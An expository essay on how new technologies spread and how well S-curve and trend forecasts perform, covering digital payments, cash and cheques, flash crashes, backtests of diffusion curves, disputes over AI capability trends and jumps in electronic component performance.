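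To test for network effects, the researchers combined records of SINPE Móvil payments with data on where people lived and worked and who their relatives were. About three-quarters of payments were between neighbors, coworkers or relatives. Because people choose many of their contacts, and friends may adopt the same app for some shared reason, the researchers looked at workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs and then joined firms where more or fewer colleagues used the app.

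Workers without the app were more likely to adopt it if more of their new colleagues had it, but that could be because colleagues told them about it. The 1,554 workers who had the app before they were laid off provide a better test, since they already knew about it. When the share of users among their coworkers rose by ten percentage points, they made roughly 10 percent more payments. Those who moved to a firm with fewer users tended to use the app less. Workers do not choose new employers at random, but the result held after the researchers controlled for wages, previous use of the app and how heavily each firm's staff used it.

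A model with network effects alone did not reproduce the slow start. Only about 5 percent of adults had heard of the app in 2017, so Alvarez and colleagues added a Bass-type process in which people hear about the app from others. The combined model matched adoption in the median neighborhood and predicted that it would eventually reach 93 percent.

*Drivers of Digital Payment Adoption*, by Argente, Gonzalez Alvarez and colleagues, compares Costa Rica's SINPE Móvil with similar services in Brazil (Pix) and Mexico (CoDi). SINPE Móvil and Pix reached nearly all income groups within five years, while few people used CoDi and most who did had high incomes. A critical mass of users would produce this pattern, but the two successful services also had low adoption costs, early publicity and better coordination among providers. Three countries are too few to separate these causes.

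### Crashes faster than people can react

Some researchers have described the replacement of human traders by computers as a phase transition. The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues identified 18,520 very brief crashes and spikes in American share prices between 2006 and 2011. Their preprint, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), and the version published in 2013 interpreted these events as evidence of a transition between two phases. In the first, people have time to assess information and act alongside machines, while in the second only machines can react.

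For crashes, they placed the boundary at about 650 milliseconds, which they compared to the time a chess grandmaster needs to respond to a threat. Events became much more common below this duration, and other statistics also changed at the boundary. But the boundary separates short events from long ones within the same market, where people and machines could both trade during an afternoon that also contained a half-second crash. It doesn't identify a date when the market changed, so it cannot show that machine trading suddenly replaced human trading.

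Researchers also disagree about whether fast trading programs caused the events. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, attributed at least 60 percent of those they studied mainly to large market orders. A market order is an instruction to buy or sell immediately at the best available prices. A large enough order uses up the best offers and is then filled at worse and worse prices, so the price moves within milliseconds. A person could place such an order. Large orders were also more common during the financial crisis, which would help explain why the events were more common then too.

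Fewer than 40 percent of prices recovered completely within the next 100 trades, although a quarter had almost recovered after a single trade. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025) extended the comparison beyond 2007–08 to 2014 and 2021, by which time trading was almost entirely automated, and described the causes as still disputed.

### The end of cheques and the end of cash

In December 2009 the Payments Council, which set strategy for Britain's payment industry, chose 31 October 2018 as the target date for closing the system that processes cheques. The plan depended on a review in 2016 to check that adequate alternatives existed. Charities, older people and members of Parliament objected, and the council withdrew the date in July 2011.

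Cheque use kept falling anyway. Britons wrote about 4 billion cheques in 1990 and roughly 340 million in 2018, an average fall of about 8 percent a year. The council was right that cheques were disappearing from most uses, but the people who still depended on them had enough political support to stop the closure. The managers of the ARPANET faced no such opposition when they switched off its old protocol. Banks later began processing images of cheques, which made the remaining ones quicker to clear.

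In Sweden, Niklas Arvidsson, Jonas Hedman and Björn Segendorf calculated when shops would stop gaining from accepting cash. They compared the cost of handling cash with the profit a shop would lose on sales if it refused cash. Much of the handling cost, such as counting the takings and having them collected, does not shrink in proportion to cash sales, so each cash payment becomes more expensive as cash payments become rarer, much as each telegram did when traffic fell. Using a survey of retailers, they estimated that shops would break even when cash made up about 7 percent of payments. Extrapolating the decline in cash use, they predicted that it would reach that level on 24 March 2023.

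Swedish shops did not stop taking cash on the forecast date. In surveys by the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, the share of people who had paid cash for their latest shop purchase fell from 39 percent in 2010 to about 10 percent by 2020, then changed little. The forecast was based on a continuing decline, but the remaining cash users were less willing to switch. Shops may also keep accepting cash past the break-even point, at a slight loss, to avoid annoying customers.

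The government had also begun to protect cash. Since January 2021, Sweden's largest banks have had to provide places where people can withdraw cash and businesses can deposit their takings. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, officials became more concerned that an attack could stop electronic payments, and in 2024 they advised households to keep enough cash for about a week. That December, an official inquiry proposed requiring some public bodies and businesses to accept cash. Nobody could have predicted this from shops' costs, because the new reason for keeping cash was national defense.

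### Why banknotes increase as cash payments fall

The amount of cash in circulation is a poor guide to how often people pay with it. In the European Central Bank's surveys, cash accounted for 79 percent of shop payments in the euro area in 2016 and 52 percent in 2024. Over the same period, the value of euro notes in circulation rose from about €1.1 trillion to €1.6 trillion.

Notes in circulation include those that people keep as savings or hold abroad, as well as those they spend:

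notes in circulation = (yearly cash spending / times each note is spent per year) + notes held as savings or abroad

The total value of notes in circulation can rise even as people spend less cash, because people also keep notes as savings. Suppose people spend 100 billion a year in cash and each note used for spending changes hands ten times a year. They need 10 billion in notes for payments. If they keep another 40 billion as savings, the total is 50 billion. If cash spending then halves while savings grow by a fifth, the notes needed for payments fall to 5 billion but savings rise to 48 billion, so the total rises to 53 billion. Low interest rates encourage people to save in cash because bank deposits then earn little more than cash does. People also withdraw cash when they fear a crisis.

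Growth in incomes and prices has a similar effect. The value of India's banknotes more than doubled between March 2016 and March 2025, even as phone payments became common. The economy also more than doubled in money terms, so the notes stayed at roughly 11 or 12 percent of GDP. Finding out whether electronic payments have displaced cash therefore requires a survey of payments rather than figures for banknotes in circulation.

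### What became of the internet of money

Gruen hoped in 2016 for an "internet of money" that would displace the biggest banks. The new systems that spread most widely over the next decade were instant-payment services, several of which central banks built or run. Brazilians made more than 60 billion payments through Pix in 2024, less than five years after its launch. In surveys by Brazil's central bank, the share of people who used cash fell from 83.6 percent in 2021 to 68.9 percent in 2024. In the 2024 survey, 76.4 percent used Pix, so many people must have used both.

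These services have displaced some cash and made small transfers cheaper. Most SINPE Móvil users, for example, can send about $310 a day without a fee. But the services still depend on banks, and a SINPE Móvil user must have an account at a financial institution. Araujo found that the app's wide adoption reduced Costa Rican banks' operating expenses after the pandemic. In that respect the new system strengthened banks, though Gruen had expected it to weaken them.

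Cryptocurrencies had much less effect on everyday payments. In the US Federal Reserve's yearly household surveys from 2021 to 2024, no more than about 3 percent of adults had used them to buy something or send money in the previous year. Far more held them as an investment.

Stablecoins are digital tokens whose issuers promise to keep them worth a fixed amount, usually one dollar, which makes them better suited to payments. About $300 billion worth were in circulation by late 2025. But the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, surveyed its members in 2023 and reported that people rarely used stablecoins for payments outside cryptocurrency markets. Its 2025 annual economic report concluded that stablecoins fell short of what an economy's main form of money needs to do. Their total value is also a weak measure of displacement because a token, like a banknote,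 can sit unused or change hands many times a day.

Pix and SINPE Móvil mainly handle domestic payments, so they would not have spared Gruen the commission on his payment to an American airline. The BIS has designed a scheme called Nexus that would link national instant-payment systems and let the banks already in those systems offer cheap cross-border transfers.

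## How accurate are S-curve forecasts when tested?

An S-curve forecast can be badly wrong even if the technology goes on to follow an S-curve, mainly because the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data.

### Why early data hide the ceiling

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, described a family of S-curves, also called sigmoids, that have different ceilings but start out exactly the same. Growth is purely exponential until the technology reaches half its ceiling, and only then begins to slow:

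dy/dt = k y × min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

Here y is the number of users, L is the ceiling and k is the early growth rate. The last term is the smaller of two values, so it equals 1 until y reaches L/2 and then falls to zero at the ceiling.

Suppose a service starts with 1 million users and grows at a continuous rate of 25 percent a year until it reaches half its ceiling, then slows. Whether the ceiling is 10, 20 or 50 million, the service has 4.5 million users in year 6. By year 12 it has 9.4, 16 or 20 million respectively, and by year 18 it has 10, 20 or 46 million. A forecaster in year 6 could not tell which ceiling was right, even with perfect daily data up to then.

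A logistic curve is easier in principle, because its percentage growth rate falls slightly from the beginning, and three exact readings are enough to calculate its ceiling. But at 5 percent of the ceiling, a growth rate that began at 25 percent a year is still 23.75 percent, and ordinary fluctuations easily hide the difference. The forecaster also has to assume that the curve is logistic, which the early data cannot confirm.

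After the midpoint the difficulty reverses, and new data narrow down the ceiling but add little information about the original growth rate. Sandberg and colleagues illustrated the change by repeatedly fitting a logistic curve to a simulated epidemic as cases came in. Until the true midpoint, each fit placed the midpoint close to the date of the forecast, so anyone relying on the fits would have kept predicting that growth was about to slow.

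Real forecasters have made similar mistakes. Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 paper that predicted a peak in COVID-19 late that October and 14.12 million infections worldwide. By the time they wrote, the count was at least ten times as high. They acknowledge that later waves and government failures also contributed to the error.

Marketing researchers and forecasters had known about the problem for decades. Van den Bulte and Lilien documented in 1997 that estimates from limited early data can be systematically biased. The next year, Meade and Islam simulated data from known curves and found that a good fit was not enough to show that a forecaster had chosen the right curve. They blamed "insufficient evidence available in the time series data".

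### How far off the fitted ceiling can be

In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) measured the bias by simulation. He generated 10,000 histories from a logistic curve with a known ceiling and added random fluctuations. He then estimated the ceiling using only data from before the technology reached 5 percent of it.

He compared two common methods. The first tries many possible ceilings and keeps the one that brings the Fisher–Pry plot closest to a straight line. The second fits the S-curve directly to the amounts by minimizing the squared errors.

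| Method | Median estimate (true ceiling = 1) | Middle half of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Straightest Fisher–Pry line | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.55 |
| Direct fit to the amounts | 0.7 | 0.2 to 20 |

The straight-line method is in one respect more dangerous than the direct method, because its estimates agree fairly well with one another and are nearly all too low. The direct method has a smaller typical bias, but it can easily give a ceiling 20 times too high. It does badly partly because it assumes fluctuations have the same absolute size throughout, whereas the simulated ones grew with the technology at first.

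Both methods also put the midpoint too early. It was ten years away, but the straight-line method typically placed it seven years away. The resulting forecasts were accurate until the technology reached about 20 percent of its ceiling, and then fell further behind. The bias disappeared only once Wagenvoort included data up to 30 or 40 percent of the ceiling. Estimates of the growth rate were about right from the start.

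Wagenvoort suggests that this bias may partly explain Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. He also devised a correction that simulates many curves with the estimated growth rate and noise, measures how far the fitted ceilings fall short, and scales up the original estimate to match. In simulations, the median corrected estimate was close to the true ceiling, and the middle half of estimates fell between 0.6 and 1.25 times the true value. But the correction works only if real fluctuations behave like the simulated ones, and it is less accurate when fluctuations are large.

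### A backtest on 120 technologies

To test S-curves, Wagenvoort and three co-authors collected 1,362 historical data series and kept 120, each for a different technology, from canals to mobile phones. They made forecasts from various points in the past, using only the data up to each point, and compared them with what happened.

Their preferred curve is asymmetric. The technology's growth rate at any moment is

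k [1 − (Y/L)^β]

where Y is its current level and L is its ceiling. Setting β to 1 gives the logistic curve. They set β to 2/3, which makes growth slow down sooner. At 10 percent of the ceiling, the growth rate has already fallen by 22 percent, compared with 10 percent on a logistic curve. The largest yearly additions come at about 46 percent of the ceiling instead of 50. After they rescaled all 120 histories to the same speed, size and date, this one curve accounted for 93 percent of the variation.

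That tests how well the curves fit data already known, and the forecasts were much less accurate. The table gives the typical factor by which forecasts were too high or too low, calculated from the thesis's median errors. It includes the Gompertz curve, an older asymmetric S-curve whose growth rate falls steeply from the start.

| Level when the forecast was made | Asymmetric curve (β = 2/3) | Logistic | Gompertz |
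|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of ceiling | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Wagenvoort's tables show that forecasts made when a technology had reached 5 percent of its final level were typically off by a factor of about 2.5, although he describes them as typically within a factor of two. The tables report errors as natural logarithms, and the typical value is about 0.9, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.5. For a technology that eventually reached 100 units, a typical forecast made when it had 5 would have put the final level at about 40 or about 240. Half the forecasts were further off than that. Assuming no further growth would have been far worse, with an error of a factor of 20.

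Only 68 of the 120 technologies had enough early data for a forecast from 5 percent. The Gompertz curve has the smallest errors in the lower rows, but its forecasts were biased. Its median forecast from 5 percent was about half the actual value, while the other two curves were close to unbiased. Wagenvoort preferred the asymmetric curve because it was less biased than the Gompertz curve and its stated uncertainty was more reliable.

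Each forecast gave a range of possible outcomes and their probabilities. Such forecasts are *well calibrated* if outcomes fall in each part of the range as often as predicted. For example, about 90 percent of technologies given a 90 percent chance of staying below some level should do so. At first, the largest gap between the predicted and actual proportions was about 30 percentage points for forecasts from 5 percent. More technologies than predicted grew past the upper part of the range.

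Wagenvoort therefore widened the ranges, especially upward, which cut the gap to about 14 points. He used the same 120 technologies to choose how much to widen them, but leaving each one out in turn gave almost the same result. When he tried the procedure on artificial histories that followed his model exactly, the ranges needed hardly any widening, so real technologies departed from the curve in ways that the model's noise term did not cover.

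The test was also somewhat easier than real forecasting. He chose β and one other constant from the complete histories, including the years he was trying to forecast. He could tell that a technology was at 5 percent of its ceiling only because he had the later data. A forecaster at the time would not have known whether the figure was 5 percent or 50.

Forecasts can be wrong even when the ceiling is known. Wagenvoort also gave the model each technology's ceiling and used it to forecast when the technology would reach half that level. With data up to 2.5 percent of the ceiling, the typical forecast was about eight years too late. With data up to 10 percent, it was less than two years late, but the range that should have contained 68 percent of the actual dates contained only 33 percent. Widening the range raised this to 55 percent.

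The Bass model did clearly worse, with forecasts that were far too low and very poorly calibrated. Wagenvoort set its imitation coefficient to 14 times its innovation coefficient so that growth would peak at almost the same point as on his preferred curve. He drew no strong conclusion from the result because he had tuned the starting assumptions for the asymmetric curve and did not adjust them for Bass.

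Forecasters can also do better than a Bass curve by modeling why people adopt. Souyris, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems*, used household data from Austin, Texas. In their model, a household weighs the financial return on solar panels, is influenced by neighbors who have them, and can wait for a better time to buy. On held-out data, the model predicted new installations more accurately than a Bass model did. But it needs detailed data on costs, rebates and houses, which nobody has for most technologies, and the researchers tested it in only one metropolitan area.

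### What the 120 technologies leave out

Wagenvoort included a technology only if it had reached at least 80 percent of its estimated ceiling. He needed this rule to compare forecasts with a known outcome, but it removed 290 series. He also cut off any decline after a technology's peak. Like Fisher and Pry's list of substitutions, the test therefore cannot show how often a promising technology stalls early.

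The databases mostly record technologies that succeeded, although a product that stalled after winning a few percent of its market could still qualify, because Wagenvoort estimated each ceiling from the technology's own history. He found similar results with a larger set of 154 technologies, which restored series he had removed partly by judgment. The restored series came from the same databases and had also passed the 80 percent rule, so adding them does not make up for the missing failures.

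The rule also affects how his results compare with those of Comin, Hobijn and Rovito. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (2006), they found that a logistic curve does not fit the spread of technologies when researchers measure how intensively people use them. The number of calls per household, for example, has no fixed upper limit, unlike the share of households with a telephone, which cannot exceed 100 percent.

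Of Wagenvoort's 120 series, 78 measure amounts, such as kilometers of railroad, and 42 measure shares. He found no significant difference in how well his curve fitted the two groups. This can be reconciled with the findings of Comin and colleagues, because his 80 percent rule excluded any series that kept growing without levelling off. Comin and colleagues also found that the logistic systematically fails in the early stage, and Wagenvoort's results agree. Some of his technologies grew faster than exponentially until they reached about 1 percent of their ceiling, which his own curve does not capture either.

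A technology's output can outgrow its apparent ceiling when the whole market keeps growing. Natural gas and hydropower had roughly steady shares of the world's useful energy (the energy left after conversion losses), and forecasts of those shares did reasonably well in a 30-year backtest. Forecasts of their total output failed the same test, because world energy use kept growing by about 2 percent a year and pushed both above the forecast range. Raising the ceiling at that rate fixed the forecasts for gas and hydropower, but it would have been wrong for oil, which grew more slowly than the market.

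### Solar and nuclear power

Wagenvoort could narrow down the ceiling very little for solar power. He estimated that in 2024 solar had reached between 0.3 and 14 percent of its eventual level, with a median of 2.2 percent. Its growth was still almost indistinguishable from a noisy exponential.

His median forecast is that solar will supply about 80 petawatt-hours (80 trillion kilowatt-hours) of useful energy a year by 2050, up from 1.9 in 2024. That is roughly all the useful energy the world consumes today, and about ten times the typical figure in the scenarios that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change collected for its sixth assessment report. The 90 percent range runs from 13 to 470 petawatt-hours. The bottom of that range is nearly seven times the 2024 level and the top is 36 times the bottom, so growth is very likely under this forecast, but its size is highly uncertain.

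Official forecasters have repeatedly underestimated solar, which makes a high forecast more believable. Wagenvoort's method would also have underestimated it. When he applied it to data up to 2010, the median forecast was too low, and the actual figure for 2024 was only just inside the 95 percent range.

His correction for underestimated ceilings gave a separate forecast of about 9,000 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2030, which requires growth of about 30 percent a year from the 2024 level. According to Souyris and colleagues, the world added a record 511 gigawatts in 2025, an increase of about 27 percent that brought the total to roughly 2,400. Capacity is therefore slightly behind the forecast and would need to grow about 30 percent a year for the next five years to meet it.

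Nuclear power was once in a similar position. It grew by about 30 percent a year during its rapid expansion, and Wagenvoort's method, given data up to 1974, forecast about 11,000 terawatt-hours of useful energy for 2024. The actual figure was about 2,500, which was inside the forecast's 95 percent range but near the bottom. Accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, and the regulation that followed, slowed growth in a way the earlier data could not have revealed. Given data up to 1984, when the slowdown had begun, the method produced a reasonable forecast.

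### Forecasting ownership without a history

Companies and regulators often want a forecast before a product has any sales. Vartanova, Selling and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how many people own a product from what people think of it, in *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history*. In 2022 they asked 678 American adults about 65 consumer technologies. Respondents said which ones their households owned and rated the usefulness, enjoyment, ease of use and social approval of those they knew. Another 683 people answered the ownership questions in 2025.

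The researchers then predicted ownership of each technology from a model fitted to the other 64. They also had two AI models supply the ratings, and compared all the results with predictions based only on each technology's age.

| Basis of the prediction | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Age of the technology only | 14.4 |
| Age and people's ratings | 12.0 |
| Age and GPT-5.5's ratings | 7.5 |
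| Age and Claude Opus 4.7's ratings | 7.1 |

The AI ratings look much better, but the models produced them in 2026, when their training data already covered which of these products had become common. That data may have led the models to rate failed gadgets as less useful. People's ratings give a more modest improvement, and those respondents also knew in 2022 which products were popular.

Such a method could help estimate the eventual level of ownership, the hardest part of an S-curve forecast, because it gives some evidence that does not come from early sales figures. However, it predicts how many people own a product at a certain age, which may be well below the eventual level. The ratings also predicted changes in ownership from 2022 to 2025 no better than assuming that ownership would stay the same. Vartanova and colleagues have published forecasts of 2027 ownership for eleven products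 launched in 2025 and 2026, which will be a fairer test because nobody yet knows the outcome.

### The forecast that AI progress was slowing

A recent dispute about AI shows the same problems arising when forecasters extrapolate a measure of performance. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gives them software and research tasks and estimates how long each task would take a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time. In March 2025, METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

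Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, replied that the data fitted an S-curve at least as well. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and found that growth passed its inflection point on 6 June 2025.

The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so an inflection point in June 2025 implied a ceiling of only a few hours. Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were. They said that they were not offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible.

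Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential, about 27 compared with 340. But they fitted their curve to minimize that error, while METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. On a logarithmic scale, a model that beats the trend by a factor of two counts equally in 2019 and 2025. When the error is measured in units of time, the newest models dominate the result because their horizons are long. The S-curve also had an extra adjustable number. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the two errors were not directly comparable.

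They also proposed a second model that gives a reason to expect a slowdown. In it, a system's ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for training it to reason step by step. They estimated that the first curve passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that the second would pass its own in June 2026. They proved that when successive S-curves are multiplied together, total growth weakens as each one levels off and stops after the last. Steady exponential growth would therefore require continued breakthroughs.

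Later models soon exceeded the S-curve. *how to game the metr plot* gives an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the data. The 95 percent interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, too wide for this result alone to settle whether the model had exceeded the curve. But *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that going from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 added more hours than all previous progress combined, which puts Opus 4.6 above nine and a half hours.

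In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. The June 2025 date for the inflection point was therefore wrong. *Position*, the version of the Wharton paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, still states in its abstract that the inflection point has passed.

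METR's original trend was also too low. Doubling every seven months from one hour in March 2025 would have given about seven hours by November 2026, roughly a quarter of the reported 27 hours. The comparison is only approximate, because METR used a new, harder set of tasks for the 27-hour measurement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that the original chart, which METR updated with each new model, ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026.

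The failure of one S-curve does not show that growth will stay exponential. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an analysis that included models up to GPT-5.2, fitted four kinds of trend to METR's results: one exponential, one accelerating, one that could do either, and one that levelled off. All four fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The forecast date for reaching tasks that take a person a month was September 2028 with the exponential trend and November 2027 with the accelerating one. The trend that levelled off almost never reached such tasks.

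Market share cannot exceed 100 percent, so its forecasters have an upper bound for the ceiling. The length of task that an AI model can complete has no known limit, so forecasters have to estimate its ceiling entirely from the fitted curve or from separate evidence about what limits progress.

### How long should an unexplained trend last?

The writer Scott Alexander used the Wharton forecast as his main example in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepted that every exponential trend must eventually level off, but objected to people assuming that a trend would level off just as they were examining it. His other examples were official forecasts of solar power and the United Nations' repeated predictions that falling birth rates would soon stabilize.

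Alexander proposed Lindy's law as a default for trends that nobody understands. The rule is to expect a trend to last about as long again as it already has. He dated the current era of AI progress from 2019, so by this rule it would last about seven more years. He put the chance that it would end within two years at 22 percent.

These figures follow from assuming that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. If it has lasted T years, it will continue for at least another t years only if we are now within the first T/(T + t) of its total lifetime. The chance of that is

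T/(T + t)

With T = 7 and t = 2, the chance is 7/9, or 78 percent, so the chance of an earlier end is 22 percent. The chance is half when t equals T, so seven years is the median. Alexander also calls it the average, but the average under this formula is infinite, because very long lifetimes are too likely for it to be finite.

We can test the rule on a logistic curve, taking the inflection point as the end of the trend. Suppose that k is 0.25 a year and that people first notice the technology at 1 percent of its ceiling.

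| Current level | Years since 1% | Years left until the inflection point |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of ceiling | 6.6 | 11.8 |
| 10% | 9.6 | 8.8 |
| 30% | 15.0 | 3.4 |

The rule is nearly right at 10 percent, too cautious before that and much too optimistic afterward. Its errors balance out if people apply it at random moments. But if they start arguing about a slowdown only once a technology is large and conspicuous, they will tend to apply the rule late, when it overstates how much longer growth will last.

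The rule failed for American mail. By 1998, mail had grown for about 158 years, with some pauses, so the rule would have given a median of another 158 years of growth and only a 6 percent chance that a lasting decline would begin within ten years. A long decline did begin within that time. One such case does not refute the rule, which allows for unlikely events. A fair test would need many trends that researchers had selected without knowing how they ended.

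Solar power shows why other knowledge should override the rule. Solar output grew almost exponentially from 1975 to 2024, so the rule gives a median forecast of 49 more years of such growth. If output grew 30 percent a year for that long, solar panels would produce about 730,000 petawatt-hours a year, around half the energy in all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Alexander recommends the rule only when people cannot model what drives a trend, so he would not apply it here. But people usually know something about a trend's limits, and even rough knowledge of them can matter more than the trend's age.

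The answer also depends on when the trend began. Alexander starts in 2019, but Ge and colleagues attribute recent progress mainly to reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Someone applying the rule to that trend in September 2026 would have expected it to last only another two years, with a 50 percent chance of it ending sooner. Alexander's argument gives no way to choose between the two dates.

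His rule is more useful against the claim that AI progress must be about to slow simply because all exponentials end. That claim requires evidence of a particular limit, which neither the shape of the early curve nor the existence of a ceiling provides. But the rule predicts only how long a trend will last before it changes, and the trend could then speed up or slow down. METR estimates that the time horizon, which had been doubling every seven months, is already doubling faster.

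## Does technical performance itself advance in jumps?

METR's time horizons measure performance, not adoption. Imitation can make adoption jump while performance barely changes. A company may also double the speed of its chips in one product launch and then need ten years to sell the new chip to most of its customers.

### Curves, cycles and limits

Richard Foster of the consulting firm McKinsey gave the best-known account of how a technology's performance improves in his book *Innovation* (1986). He plotted performance against the money and work that companies had put into the technology. Performance improves slowly at first, because companies are still learning and many experiments fail. Once they find out what works, progress is rapid until they approach a physical limit and each further gain takes more money and work. By then, another technology based on a different principle has often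 started its own S-curve at a lower level of performance, and it overtakes the old one as the old one levels off. Foster advised companies to watch for the levelling off and switch in time.

Foster plots performance against effort, so the pace in years depends on spending. If $20 million of research takes a technology from 10 to 90 percent of its limit, that progress takes ten years at $2 million a year and two years at $10 million a year. On a chart of performance by year, a large budget can make a gradual rise look like a jump, and a budget cut can make a technology look as if it has reached its limit.

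Anderson and Tushman (1990) described a cycle that begins with a *technological discontinuity*, an innovation far better than the best product or process in use, such as the rotary kiln in cement making. Companies then compete with rival versions until most of the industry settles on one, the *dominant design*. Small improvements follow until the next discontinuity. In the histories of cement, glass and minicomputers, Anderson and Tushman found that most technical progress occurred while designs were still competing. The original breakthrough never became the dominant design, and dominant designs lagged behind the best performance available.

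Foster's advice works only if a company can tell where the limit is. Clayton Christensen studied the history of disk drives and argued in the first of two 1992 papers that manufacturers often misjudged it. Individual components, such as the heads that read and write data, improved along S-curves, but the curves flattened at different levels in different companies. IBM switched from ferrite to thin-film heads well before Hitachi and Fujitsu, which kept getting better results from ferrite. A company that expects an old technology to stall may cause the stall by moving its engineers to something else. Companies that switched early gained no strategic advantage.

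Christensen's companion paper, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992), deals with *architecture*, the way a product's components fit together. New companies had an advantage over established ones in architecture but not in components. Smaller disk drives at first held less data than the drives they later replaced, but they fitted into desktop computers. The small drive would therefore appear as a leap forward on a chart of size but a step backward on a chart of capacity.

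Sood and Tellis (2005) tested Foster's account on 14 technologies in four markets: lighting, computer memory, monitors and printers. Performance tended to stay flat for long periods and then rise sharply, rather than following the single S-curve that Foster's account implies for each technology. His account also implies that each successful newcomer overtakes its rival once, but the curves of two rivals seldom crossed just once. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) built a forecasting model, Step And Wait, that allows for both the flat periods and the sharp rises. It predicted performance better than the Bass and Gompertz curves.

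### Jumps in 1.74 million component records

M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) ran a much larger test on electronic components in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, combining 1,739,040 product records from the catalogs of two distributors, DigiKey and Mouser. They chose 29 capabilities by hand, such as the clock speed of memory chips. To track the best performance on sale, they took the level that only the top 1 percent of products exceeded each year, and treated the highest level to date as the record. They counted an *advance* when this record rose by more than about 26 percent, and defined an *episode* as an unbroken run of years with advances.

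Of the 63 episodes, 49 (77.8 percent) lasted a single observed year. M'Hamdi and Jeong also examined 73 three-year periods that began with an advance. On average, the first year accounted for 79.3 percent of the period's improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale.

These results depend partly on the threshold. A capability that improved by 25 percent every year would show no advances, while one that improved by 27 percent would show a single episode spanning the whole record. M'Hamdi and Jeong tried thresholds from 12 percent to a doubling, and the share of episodes that lasted one year stayed between 72 and 83 percent. At a threshold of about 2.5-fold, only 18 episodes remained, and all lasted one year.

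Episodes will also be short if advances are rare. In a wider panel of 204 capabilities, advances occurred in 270 of 2,449 yearly readings, or 11 percent. If they fell at random at that rate, there would be an 89 percent chance of no advance in the year after one. If every advance were also the same size and nothing improved in other years, the first year would supply an average of 89 percent of a three-year gain.

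| Pattern of progress | Episodes lasting one year | First year's share of three-year gain |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth of 27% a year | None | 33% |
| Equal advances at random in 11% of years | 89% | 89% |
| The 29 capabilities | 77.8% | 79.3% |

The comparison is only rough because the 29 capabilities may have advanced more often than the wider panel. They clearly did not improve at a steady 27 percent a year, but occasional, unrelated advances could explain the concentration without a longer cycle of stability and upheaval.

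Letting a record stand until a later year beats it can even make smooth progress look like a jump. Suppose the yearly figure for top products rises by 10 percent a year, from 100 to 110, 121, 133, 146 and 161, but a few unusual products lift the second figure to 150. The record then goes from 100 to 150, stays there for three more years and rises to 161. The data show one big advance and a long pause, although five of the six yearly figures lie on a smooth curve. A few products can easily have this effect because M'Hamdi and Jeong accepted years with as few as 40 products, in which the top 1 percent is less than one product.

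Apparent jumps also depend on the time step. When a year had too few records, M'Hamdi and Jeong measured the gain since the last usable year, so several years of progress could appear as one year's. Even complete yearly data could not distinguish a single launch from twelve monthly improvements. They acknowledged that to demonstrate a punctuated process, they would have to compare the data with models of smooth progress and of rare events.

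Most products stayed well below the record. For the median capability, only 1.46 percent of catalog entries reached at least three-quarters of the record. Among programmable chips called FPGAs, the typical size of the less powerful models fell during years when the record did not change. These figures count catalog entries, so they describe what companies offered and not what people used.

M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to forecast when the next advance would come. Their simpler model used four facts about a capability's history, such as the time since its last advance. They compared it with a model that also used twenty indicators of the surrounding market, including the number of manufacturers near the top and how quickly typical products were improving. For each year from 2005 to 2023, they trained both models on earlier years and forecast that year's advances. The score was the chance that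 a model would rank a randomly chosen case with an advance above a randomly chosen case without one, so guessing would score 0.5.

The extra indicators lowered the score by 0.042 on average and made it worse in 15 of the 19 years. The larger model was also overconfident. In the 40 cases where it gave a 30 to 40 percent chance of an advance, an advance followed only 10 percent of the time. These results don't rule out that markets influence technical progress, because the data contained no prices or sales and some of the earliest forecasts were based on only 55 past readings. There was also no sign that an advance became more likely the longer a capability had gone without one.

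### A search for jumps in history

The research group AI Impacts studied how often technologies had advanced abruptly in the past, to help judge whether AI might do so. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above the earlier trend and measures its size in years of progress at the previous rate. A moderate discontinuity is worth 10 to 100 years, and a large one at least 100. A robust discontinuity diverges clearly from the past trend.

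This measure makes jumps harder to find in fast-moving fields. A sudden tenfold improvement equals 231 years of progress at 1 percent a year, but less than six years at 50 percent. On a trend that doubles every seven months, as METR's first did, even a ten-year discontinuity would require a sudden improvement of more than 100,000-fold.

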